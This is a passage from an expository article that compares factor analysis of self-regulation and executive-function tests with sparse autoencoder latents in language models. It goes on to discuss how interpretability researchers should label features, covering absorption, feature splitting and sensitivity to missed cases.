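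### What agreed with the textbooks

Most of the survey factors either matched a single existing scale, such as financial risk-taking, or combined scales that psychologists already considered closely related. The sensation-seeking factor, for example, drew on four questionnaires. A few factors were broader, including one for goal-directedness that combined goal-setting, self-control, grit and thinking about the future.

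The survey tree also had a self-control branch with two clusters, one mainly about impulsivity and the other about attitudes to long-term goals, such as grit and beliefs about willpower. Eisenberg and colleagues considered self-control a reasonable higher-level construct for organising these measures. This doesn't contradict their conclusion about self-regulation, because the branch contains only surveys and doesn't predict every outcome by itself.

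Among the tasks, temporal discounting had its own factor and cluster. Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. Psychologists already treated it as a separate quantity, and the tasks that measure it were only weakly related to the others.

Three more task factors matched a standard theory of quick decisions, the drift-diffusion model. According to this model, people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, then respond. If we ignore random variation, the response time is

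time = a / v + t

where a is the threshold, v is the rate at which evidence accumulates (the drift rate), and t is the non-decision time needed to perceive the stimulus and make the movement. With a threshold of 1, a rate of 4 per second and a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds, a response takes 0.55 seconds. A more cautious person with a threshold of 1.6 takes 0.7 seconds.

Each of the three quantities had its own factor across many tasks. The team had calculated these quantities using the model, so they were bound to be among the variables, but someone's caution in one task could have been unrelated to their caution in another. The fifth factor covered slower tasks that allow for strategy, including tests of working memory, intelligence and risk-taking.

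### What did not agree

The results differed most from the textbooks on response inhibition. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a stimulus, but on some trials a signal appears and they must hold back. The usual measure of response inhibition is the stop-signal reaction time, an estimate of how long a person takes to stop. It loaded mainly on the same factor as non-decision time, which psychologists normally treat as separate from response inhibition.

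Stopping time and non-decision time may share a factor because stopping also involves perceiving a signal and changing a movement. A person who is slow at these steps might have long times on both measures. Treating the measures as separate could then be an example of the jangle fallacy, since their different names would refer partly to the same thing. But a shared factor shows only that the measures are related, not that they are identical.

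Eisenberg and colleagues note that they would probably have found a separate stop-signal factor if they had left out the non-decision times. They would then have called it response inhibition, and the result would have seemed to confirm the textbook construct.

The clusters also revealed a likely jingle fallacy. Researchers often measure willingness to take risks with the angling risk task, a game in which players repeatedly decide whether to keep risking their winnings. The task's variables clustered with working memory and decision-making, and were unrelated to people's reports of their own risk-taking. This fits earlier suggestions that such games measure how well people learn the odds.

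Working memory had no factor of its own, and its tests fell into two clusters, one with verbal tests and the other with a spatial test. Working memory could still be real, because the directions of the factors are partly a matter of choice, and a construct can appear as a cluster or a mixture of factors without lying along an axis.

Some clusters also made finer distinctions than the factors did. Stop-signal tasks include ordinary trials on which people simply respond, as in other reaction-time tasks, but the thresholds from these trials clustered separately from those in other tasks. People apparently adopt a different level of caution when they know they may have to stop.

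### How firm were the groups?

The factors were more stable than the clusters. Their loadings changed little when the team repeated the analysis on random samples of the participants. But removing a whole questionnaire or task could change the factors, especially the factors from surveys. The agreeableness factor, for instance, depended on a single personality questionnaire.

To test the clusters, the team made 5,000 slightly altered versions of the loadings, each time dropping a fifth of the variables. The clusters were moderately sensitive to these changes, and some variables switched groups more easily than others. The team left four of the 15 task clusters unnamed because their contents were so unclearly mixed. These four may be noise or constructs that nobody has identified yet.

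The number of groups was also partly a choice. The team chose the number of factors with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs a model's fit against its complexity. Other criteria gave an overlapping range of numbers rather than a single best one. Eisenberg and colleagues say the cluster tree has no natural place to cut it, "and thus no objective clusters". They used an algorithm that cuts different branches at different heights. Cutting every branch at the same height to get the same number of clusters produced nearly the same groups, so the number of clusters mattered more than the cutting method.

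Before the study, the team registered a plan to use networks of related variables. They tried this approach but switched to factor analysis and clustering, partly because the networks gave clusters without placing the variables in an interpretable space. So the data determined which variables went together, but only after the researchers had chosen the tests, the variables and the method.

### Could unreliable tasks explain the result?

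A measure is reliable if people who score high the first time also score high the second time. Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues measured reliability in the participants who completed the battery twice (*Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, 2019). It averaged 0.80 for survey variables but only 0.45 for task variables, although discounting and the drift-diffusion measures were much more reliable than most.

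Low reliability makes correlations look smaller than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose a task and a survey have a true correlation of 0.5. With the average reliabilities, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.30. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the gap between tasks and surveys.

But measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Two tasks with the same true correlation of 0.5 would have an observed correlation of only about 0.23, so this error should weaken the observed correlations among tasks even more. Yet the tasks formed five factors. The comparison is imperfect because several variables often came from the same task and could be related for that reason alone.

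Unreliability is a less likely explanation for the weak predictions. Factor scores combine many noisy variables, and their average reliability was 0.82 for tasks, close to the 0.86 for surveys. Correcting for the remaining error in the task factors would raise an R² of 0.01 to only about 0.012. Either the tasks measure abilities that have little to do with these outcomes, or laboratory behaviour predicts everyday behaviour poorly.

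The surveys had an advantage in this comparison, because participants reported the outcomes themselves. Someone might describe themselves as impulsive because they know that they drink a lot. In that case, the survey would be asking about drinking indirectly. The difference between 0.10 and 0.01 is therefore not good evidence that surveys measure the causes of behaviour better than tasks do.

### Differences between people and mechanisms within them

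Factor analysis of this kind describes how people differ, but it can't directly show which mechanisms operate in one person's mind. People with long arms usually have long legs, so a factor analysis of body measurements would put both lengths on a single factor for size, even though arms and legs are separate parts.

A mechanism can also exist without producing correlations between test scores. If everyone took exactly the same time to stop, stop-signal scores couldn't correlate with anything, but each person would still have a mechanism for stopping. Many laboratory tasks became popular because almost everyone shows the expected effect. This makes them useful for studying a shared mechanism, but it can make them poor measures of how people differ.

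Eisenberg and colleagues claim that self-regulation isn't a coherent trait, but they don't deny that people have systems for particular functions, such as detecting conflicts between responses. To find out whether stopping and non-decision time share a mechanism, researchers would need to change one in a person and see whether the other changed, or compare the brain activity involved. Bissett, Eisenberg and colleagues have since shared data from 103 adults who did ten tasks in a brain scanner, which could help with comparing brain activity (*Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data evaluating the construct of self-regulation*).

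### Did later studies find the same structure?

Vaghi, Hagen and colleagues (2022), in *Relating psychiatric symptoms and self-regulation during the COVID-19 crisis*, used the same battery and data from the same group of people. They set aside 102 participants, whom they tested again in 2020, and repeated the factor analysis on data from other participants, using 113 task variables and 61 survey variables. They found four task factors and eight survey factors, compared with five and twelve in the original analysis.

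The four task factors were the three from the drift-diffusion model and the one for slower, strategic tasks. Temporal discounting no longer had its own factor, although the battery still measured it. So even one of the clearest results in the first analysis depended on which people and variables the researchers included. As before, surveys predicted people's psychiatric symptoms and tasks did not. This study shows how stable the structure is when the analysis changes, but it isn't an independent replication.

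Marek, Heep and Hildebrandt (2025) tested the broader claim with different measures in *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study*, using data from more than 11,000 American children aged nine and ten. They could not reliably establish a general self-regulation factor, and recommended three related factors, one for emotional and impulsive processes, one for deliberate control and one for tasks. This model predicted academic achievement at the time and two years later. But the researchers had decided in advance to give the tasks their own factor, partly because of Eisenberg's results, so the separation of tasks from surveys isn't an independent discovery.

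Warschburger and colleagues studied ten measures in 1,657 German primary-school children. They found one cluster of emotional measures and one of cognitive measures, connected by teachers' ratings of planning. The pattern was similar three years later. Delay of gratification was not linked to the other measures. Temporal discounting was similarly isolated in adults, although the tests were different.

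They also cite two studies of adults that found no single self-regulation factor. In one, questionnaires and tasks formed separate groups, connected by measures of self-control. The evidence against a single factor therefore comes from more than one sample, but these studies' results differ on what should replace it.

Warschburger and colleagues argue that Eisenberg's division between surveys and tasks reflects different abilities, not just different ways of measuring, because only the surveys predicted outcomes reasonably well. This argument is weak if surveys and outcomes correlate merely because both are self-reported.

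### How many executive functions are there?

A similar dispute concerns executive functions, the abilities that people use to control their thoughts and actions. In 2000, Miyake and colleagues proposed three:

- **Inhibition:** holding back automatic responses or ignoring irrelevant information.
- **Shifting:** switching between tasks.
- **Updating:** replacing information in working memory as it goes out of date.

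They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify the groups and then test how well those groups fit the data. In data from 137 young adults, three separate but related factors fitted best, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 between them. Several teams have replicated this result, but others have found fewer or different factors.

Inhibition has been the most problematic factor. In later work by Friedman, Miyake and colleagues, it was almost identical to a factor common to all the tasks. They therefore proposed a model with the common factor and separate factors for shifting and updating. The common factor may be inhibition, which most of the tasks require, or the ability to keep a goal in mind. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* (2024) offers a third interpretation. If it is right, the supposed executive ability may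 be closer to the drift rate in quick decisions, which would be another case of the jangle fallacy.

*Miyake Revisited* (Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2018 review in which Karr and colleagues showed that neither model always fits the data and that the calculations sometimes fail to reach a solution. This may be partly because researchers use different tasks, so Demeyer's team built an open set of nine tasks, three for each proposed function, and analysed results from 247 young adults.

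They preferred the model with three related factors, but the measures of fit were mixed. The table shows three of these measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) should be at least 0.95. Lower values are better for the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the BIC, which both penalise complexity.

| Model | CFI | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common factor | 0.85 | 5,651.0 | 5,714.1 |
| Three related factors | 0.88 | 5,651.5 | 5,725.2 |
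| Common factor plus shifting and updating | 0.93 | 5,650.1 | 5,734.9 |

The three-factor model falls short on the CFI, but it did well on some measures not in the table, and all nine tasks loaded significantly on their intended factors. The models have nearly the same AIC, and the single-factor model has the best BIC. The third model has the highest CFI, but its solution included a negative variance, which is impossible.

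The individual correlations show why the choice is difficult. The three inhibition tasks correlated with one another at only 0.07 to 0.13. One of them, in which people must avoid looking at a cue, correlated more strongly with an updating task (0.22) than with either of the other inhibition tasks. Another was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Conflicting words slowed people by an average of 96 milliseconds. But the reliability of this effect was only 0.20 when the team compared one half of each person's trials with the other, so the task does little to distinguish people who handle conflict well from those who handle it less well.

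The number of factors changes again when researchers add more kinds of test. Himi, Bühner and Hilbert (2021), in *Advancing the Understanding of the Factor Structure of Executive Functioning*, included tests of working memory capacity, divided attention and the ability to relate pieces of information, and found five factors in 202 young adults. Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, argue from a meta-analysis that networks of related tests describe executive functions better than the three-factor model does. Three factors may still describe the standard tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that the mind has exactly three executive functions.

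### Categories from brain-imaging articles

Researchers can use brain imaging to group mental functions without relying on differences between people. But most imaging studies also start with constructs from psychology. In *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), Beam, Potts and colleagues tried to derive the categories from 18,155 articles instead.

They collected 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks, such as "emotional memory" and "face identification task". They recorded which terms occurred in each article and which of 118 brain structures it reported as active. For each term and structure, they calculated how much more often the two appeared in the same article than they would by chance.

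Next, they grouped structures that had similar associations. They assigned each group the terms that best predicted its activity and were best predicted by it. The researchers had to choose the number of groups, k, and tried every value from 2 to 50. For their main comparison they used six groups, which they named memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Manipulation combined processing a stimulus with responding to it, which psychologists have long treated as separate stages.

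The team compared these six domains with two systems designed by experts: the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health for studying basic functions, and the DSM, the manual that psychiatrists use for diagnosis. In articles set aside for testing, links between terms and brain activity were more predictable with the six domains than with either system. This is evidence that the six domains generalise to other articles. But the team chose them to make these links predictable, whereas the DSM was designed to classify symptoms.

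The categories also inherited some existing ideas. The vocabulary came from existing sources, including RDoC, so the method could regroup psychologists' terms but couldn't invent new ones. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that the articles reflect researchers' assumptions about which functions exist. Still, the brain data made a difference, because when the team grouped the terms without it, the results were more like RDoC and the DSM.

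Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022) emphasises that none of the six domains is for emotion, whereas RDoC's experts had divided emotion into several domains. Terms for emotions were spread across memory, reward and cognition. But this result depends on the number of domains. With eight domains, the memory domain splits into one for memory, centred on the hippocampus, and one for emotion, centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory splits again, for example into encoding and recall.

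These three values of k scored well on the team's combined measure of quality. Beam and colleagues say that no set of domains is optimal for every purpose. Some divisions were more stable than others. The structures for language kept similar terms as k increased, but emotion became a separate domain only when the researchers allowed more groups, much as some latents appear only in wider dictionaries.

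## How far does the comparison with psychology hold, and how should features be named?

Factor analysis and SAEs describe their data with formulas of the same form, a constant plus a weighted sum. The parts correspond as follows:

| Test battery | SAE |
|---|---|
| One person | One input (a token in its context) |
| Score on one test | One number in the activation |
| Factor | Latent |
| Loadings of all the tests on a factor | Decoder direction of a latent |
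| A person's level on a factor | A latent's strength on an input |
| Number of factors | Width |
| Rotation | Sparsity penalty |

In both cases, the researcher's choices help to set the granularity. Eisenberg's team could have chosen a different number of factors under other criteria, just as an SAE of a different width would have different latents. Extra factors or latents can nearly always improve the fit, so something else has to limit their number. The BIC penalises every extra factor, but an SAE's sparsity penalty applies to a latent only when it is active. This helps explain why a factor analysis can have a best number of factors while an SAE's loss keeps falling as the dictionary gets wider.

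Rotation and the sparsity penalty are less alike than the other pairs. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and an input contains only blue, at strength 1. If each property has its own latent, the total strength is 1. If we rotate both latents by 45 degrees, towards "blue plus square" and "blue minus square", the same input needs 0.71 of each, or 1.41 in total. The two versions fit equally well in factor analysis, but the separate latents have a lower sparsity penalty. When an input contains both properties, the rotated latents have the lower penalty, as the "blue square" latent did. An SAE's directions are therefore less arbitrary than those of factors, but they depend on which properties tend to occur together in the text.

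### Differences between the methods

Eisenberg's team reduced 129 task variables to 5 factors, whereas Bricken and colleagues' widest dictionary had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. A factor analysis with so few factors has to merge quantities that may be distinct. A very wide dictionary can give separate latents to combinations that the model doesn't treat as units. We should therefore expect factor analysis to err towards divisions that are too coarse, and wide dictionaries towards ones that are too fine.

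Researchers also name factors and latents using different evidence. Psychologists name a factor after the tests with the highest loadings on it. The equivalent for a latent would be the neurons with the largest weights in its decoder direction, but most neurons have no clear meaning. Researchers instead look at the inputs that activate the latent most, which is like naming a factor by meeting the people who score highest on it. Tests are already named after the constructs psychologists designed them to measure, whereas passages of text have no such labels, so readers can interpret them more freely, though they can also see a theme that isn't there.

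Factor analysis of test scores compares people with one another, so it can group quantities that have separate mechanisms, such as the lengths of arms and legs. An SAE compares a single model's activations across many inputs, which is more like testing one person millions of times. That brings it closer to the mechanisms inside one system, but a latent may still mix two topics that the model represents separately if they usually appear in the same texts.

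The two fields differ most in the experiments they allow. A researcher can run the same text through a model again and get essentially the same activation, whereas people's scores on the tasks in Eisenberg's battery often changed when they repeated them. A researcher can also remove one direction from a model and leave everything else in place, but nobody can remove the non-decision time from a person's responses to see whether stopping gets faster. The ablations on "short" are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses a general S feature than any correlation between test scores could be for a psychological trait.

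### Refinement and regrouping

A new way of dividing things refines an old one if every new group lies inside a single old group. Dividing dogs into terriers, poodles and other breeds is a refinement, and we can recover the category "dog" by putting the breeds back together. In a regrouping, a new group takes some members from one old group and some from another, so no combination of the new groups restores the old ones.

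Eisenberg's results included some regrouping, with the angling risk task moving from the category of risk-taking to a group with tests of working memory and decision-making. We can't recover "measures of risk-taking" from the new groups without including memory tests. A taxonomy can accommodate a refinement by adding another level, but regrouping means that at least one of its existing categories has the wrong boundaries. Still, most of the survey factors agreed with the textbooks, so only a minority of the results seriously challenged the existing taxonomy.

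Feature splitting mostly divides a broad concept into narrower ones. Tuesday and Wednesday are still weekdays when each has its own latent. The base64 latent that puzzled Bricken's team was active on strings encoding ordinary text, and those strings are still base64. A split like this can reveal a distinction that nobody was looking for, but it gives no reason to abandon the broader concept.

Absorption is also a refinement, since it divides words that start with S into "short" and all the others. The mistake comes when a researcher then gives the second group the name of the whole category.

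Composition comes closer to regrouping because a latent such as "blue square" belongs under two categories at once, which makes the latents hard to arrange in a tree. But if the dictionary has all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, we can still recover "square" by combining the three square latents and "blue" by combining the three blue ones. We lose the original categories only if some combinations are missing. The meta-SAE results suggest that real dictionaries are less tidy, since a single latent can combine components of meaning and spelling.

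The clearest regrouping among latents is in the image model CLIP, where one latent for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. We can't infer from such examples how common regrouping is. To estimate that, researchers could check whether the words that activate each latent lie within one WordNet category or come from parts of several. They would also need to repeat the count on a model with random weights, since unrelated words can share a latent for reasons other than learned concepts.

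### Which mental categories are real?

After regrouping, psychologists must decide whether to keep the old categories. According to *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Burnston, 2022), the standard view is that categories such as memory and attention are natural kinds, meaning divisions that exist in nature. On this view, these categories explain behaviour and are present in brain activity.

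The view faces a problem when mental categories and brain mechanisms don't match one to one. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, discusses two responses, which are to accept that one category can involve many brain structures and one structure many categories, or to rethink what the categories and structures are. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, considers it unlikely that everyday mental categories fit the brain neatly. He describes one option, a new form of eliminative materialism, that would replace the everyday categories.

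Poldrack and Yarkoni (2015), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, take the more moderate position that biology should sometimes change psychological theories, even if it makes them less simple. Suppose one psychological model explains 92% of the variance in some behaviour with a single parameter, while another explains 93% with eight. On statistical grounds we would choose the first. But if each of the eight parameters corresponded to a clear biological variable and the single parameter did not, they would consider the second model more useful.

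They also defend some categories that fit the brain badly. They think it very unlikely that working memory corresponds neatly to any one region or network, but the only biologically accurate replacement might be a list of mechanisms too unwieldy for psychologists to use. In that case the fuzzy but compact term may be worth keeping. Poldrack and Yarkoni know of no general way to tell a term that has outlived its use from one that has no better replacement. They think that questions about the mind's basic parts probably have no single right answer. Some disputes may even be only about words, like whether aquamarine is blue or green.

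Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, question whether the brain could settle the matter even in principle. They describe three connected problems:

- **Operationalization.** We need to know which capacity a task measures. The stop-signal task is supposed to measure response inhibition. So is the Simon task, in which people may have to press a left-hand button for something on their right. But the Simon task might also involve choosing between responses. To find out whether the tasks measure the same capacity, researchers compare the brain mechanisms behind them.
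- **Abstraction.** Whether two mechanisms are the same depends on how much detail we include. A lodestone and an electromagnet both attract iron, but they become magnetic in different ways. No two brains are identical either, so treating their mechanisms as the same always means ignoring some differences.
- **Boundary.** We have to decide what belongs to a mechanism. An electromagnet's power source could be part of the magnet or a background condition that lets it work.

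The answers to the last two depend on which capacity we want to explain, which brings us back to the choice of tasks. Francken and colleagues call this circle the "cycle of kinds" and don't think it is vicious, because each round can correct the one before. The scientific concept of temperature developed similarly. Researchers started from the feeling of hotness and gradually moved away from it through repeated rounds of measurement and theory.

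They conclude that the categories should be revised and that different purposes can justify different categories, although every category has to respect the causes at work in the brain. They oppose revising the categories from the bottom up, based on findings about the brain, and want more attention to behaviour and tasks. *How to build a cognitive ontology* takes up their objection and also proposes an approach centred on tasks. Poldrack and Yarkoni agree that brain data alone can't determine the list of categories, but they put more hope in large databases and formal definitions.

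Francken and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Richard Boyd's principle that we should split a category whenever we find a difference that matters for prediction, explanation or practical control. Failing to split it makes our predictions worse, and splitting it without such a difference adds detail that doesn't help us predict, explain or control anything.

### Do these arguments apply to latents?

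Boyd's principle applies directly to latents and is close to the criteria that Williams and colleagues propose for judging a decomposition. By this principle, separate latents for "the" in abstract algebra and in machine learning are worth having, whether they are finer concepts or compositions, because they help predict the next word.

The abstraction problem also applies to language models. No two texts about dogs produce the same activation, so counting both as cases of "dog" means ignoring some differences. Most differences probably have some slight effect on the output, so ignoring only those that later layers don't use would leave most of them. We would need a purpose to decide how large an effect must be to matter.

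Some concepts are easier to operationalize than others. We can check whether a word starts with S from its spelling, without relying on the model or the learned dictionary. Deception has no such independent check, so researchers would have to choose examples of deceptive text, and others could reasonably object that the examples measured something else, such as fiction or sarcasm.

Poldrack and Yarkoni's defence of compact terms is stronger for "starts with S" than for working memory. The name is convenient, and the ablations are also direct evidence for the general feature, although latent 6510 doesn't cover the whole category.

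Their argument for letting biology revise psychology is harder to apply to language models. The brain produces the behaviour that psychologists want to explain, so a mismatch with the brain counts against a psychological category. But a dictionary isn't part of the language model, and many of its latents change with the random seed. So a mismatch between a concept and a dictionary is little reason to revise the concept unless experiments on the model itself support the change. Replacing the word "dog" with a set of latents would mean giving up a stable category for units that might not recur when the dictionary is retrained.

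### What top examples leave out

If several ways of dividing concepts can be legitimate, a name has to make clear which division it refers to. The usual label, based on passages that activate the latent, can't show how many cases the latent misses. The share of cases that it catches is

P(active | concept) = P(concept | active) × P(active) / P(concept)

To use invented numbers, suppose that a latent is active on 1 text in 10,000, and every one of those texts is a harmful request. If 1 text in 1,000 is a harmful request, then

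P(active | concept) = 1 × 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1

Every example would confirm the label "harmful requests", but the latent would miss 90% of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to estimate such misses. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. Their method has three main steps:

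1. From 2 million tokens of text, collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, including the 10 that activate it most.
2. Give the passages to a language model and ask it to write 10 new ones with the same common traits.
3. Run the new passages through the model under study and calculate the share that activate the latent.

The language model that writes the passages is never given a label, so an inaccurate label can't cause a low score, as it could in earlier tests that started from written descriptions.

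Tian and colleagues first studied a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with about 1 million latents and an L0 of 107. Most latents scored well on sensitivity, but among 1,347 latents whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Each latent's sensitivity score is rough because it comes from only ten passages, but chance can't explain this many low scores. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the passages were independent, we would expect only about two of the 1,347 to score 0.5 or lower.

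To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, the team mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples and unrelated texts, then asked people to judge them without knowing which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

The weakness of this check is that a latent may follow a rule people can't see. Before Bricken's team decoded the base64 strings, they couldn't tell which ones would activate their third latent. A judge in the same position would have called strings that don't activate it indistinguishable from those that do. Low sensitivity may therefore mean that a latent has arbitrary gaps or that its real boundary is narrower than its examples suggest, and the label is misleading in either case.

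Sensitivity fell as width increased. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about 1 million, so the average share of misses roughly doubled. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with a higher L0. Both trends remained when the team adjusted for how often latents were active. In a separate comparison of seven SAE designs, wider dictionaries were less sensitive in every design, including Matryoshka SAEs.

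These averages exclude latents that were too rare to provide 15 passages and those that often stopped responding when the passages were cut to a few words on either side. The second exclusion removed 51% of the latents the team examined at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. Latents that depend on a longer context are therefore largely missing from the results, especially in the widest dictionaries. The downward trend did not depend on the exact threshold for the second exclusion.

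Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but the sensitivity test isn't designed to find it. Suppose a latent for words that start with S misses only "short", and 2% of new passages contain that word. A set of ten passages would have only about an 18% chance of including it, and without it the latent could get a perfect score. A sensitivity score estimates how many cases a latent misses, but identifying those cases requires a more specific test, such as the one for spelling.

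### Reading a latent's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive labels from the weights of the SAE and the model instead of from example passages. They compare a latent's encoder weights with the model's token vectors to see which tokens should activate it. They then compare its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token, to see which tokens the latent makes more likely. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, for example, makes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" more likely. This method is closer to how psychologists name factors, because it uses the latent's weights rather than a sample of cases.

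By their criteria, only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models favoured a coherent group of tokens, though the share ranged from about 10% to 50% with stricter or looser thresholds. Removing one of the coherent latents changed the score of its top token far more than removing another latent of similar size did, in 88% to 100% of the pairs at each layer they tested. A label based on output tokens can therefore describe a real effect, but it won't suit most latents.

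Liu and Deng also looked for latents that influence attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents concentrated their attention on a few others in at least one part of the next layer, compared with about 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Deng suggest that feature splitting may have lowered the scores of individual latents in the Llama dictionaries, which were twice as wide.

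They consider a direction x that a narrow dictionary represents with one latent. A wider dictionary might use two latents that are active together, with directions αx and (1 − α)x. A test of the first latent alone then gives

score of the split latent = α × score of the original latent

Attention can fall by a larger proportion than the score, because it depends on the score's exponential. Suppose the original latent has a score of 6 with one target and 0 with 100 others. That target gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 100), or 80%, of the attention. If α is 0.5, the score falls to 3 and the share to 17%.

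This derivation leaves out normalization, however. Liu and Deng's actual method first normalizes each decoder direction, which would cancel a difference in length alone. Dilution would still occur if the new latents pointed in different directions. A terrier latent made up equally of the "dog" direction and a component of its own lies at 45 degrees to "dog". If only the "dog" component matters to attention, the latent's score falls to 71% of the original, and its share of attention in the example falls to 41%. Both would fall by the same amount even if the latent supplied the whole "dog" direction whenever a terrier appeared.

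Liu and Deng present splitting as a hypothesis but don't test it. The difference might also come from the models, or from the wider dictionary, where each latent competes with twice as many others for attention. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to write "has no effect on attention" in a label after testing only one latent. A better test would remove the related latents together.

### Rewriting "starts with S"

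"Starts with S" is a good name for the feature that the probe detects. As a label for latent 6510 it claims too much. A fuller label would be:

> Latent 6510 in the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B (width about 16,000, L0 59) is active on many words that start with S. It has an F1 of 0.81 on the first-letter test. It is known to miss "short", where latent 1085 supplies the S direction, but the list of misses is incomplete.

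The label should include the width and L0 because another dictionary for the same layer could have different gaps. Without them, two latents might share the name "starts with S" but cover different words, which would be a new case of the jingle fallacy. Precision and recall would also be more useful than F1 alone, because latent 6510's F1 of 0.81 could mean perfect precision with about 32% of S words missed, or perfect recall with about 32% of the activating words starting with another letter.

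The number 6510 identifies the latent without describing it. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that biologists use permanent identifiers in this way. Papers may call the same protein "DARPP-32" or "protein phosphatase 1 regulatory subunit 1B", but its database entry shows that both names refer to the same thing. In the Gene Ontology, a shared catalogue of biological terms, an identifier stays the same even if biologists change the name. An identifier for a latent would let researchers correct a label without losing track of earlier results. But unlike a protein, which exists independently of the database, latent 6510 exists only in one dictionary. To connect it with a latent in another dictionary, researchers would need to measure how similar the two latents' directions and activity are.

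The Gene Ontology also records which categories are kinds of others, and a computer can use these links to draw conclusions. Doing the same with latents would be risky. If a catalogue listed "short" under "starts with S", readers would naturally but wrongly infer that the "starts with S" latent is active on "short". The catalogue could safely link the two features and record separately which latents are active on which cases.

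There is still a strong case for short labels. Nobody can read tens of thousands of entries as long as the one above, and a diagram of how latents interact has room for only a few words about each. As Poldrack and Yarkoni point out about working memory, a compact term can be useful even if it is inexact. A long label can also look more complete than it is, because it lists only the misses that someone has tested for.

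A practical compromise is to use "S words (6510)" in the text and keep the dictionary's settings, test results and known misses in a linked record. People browsing a dictionary for ideas may never need that record, but anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception should read it first. They should take an empty list of misses as a sign that nobody has looked for them.
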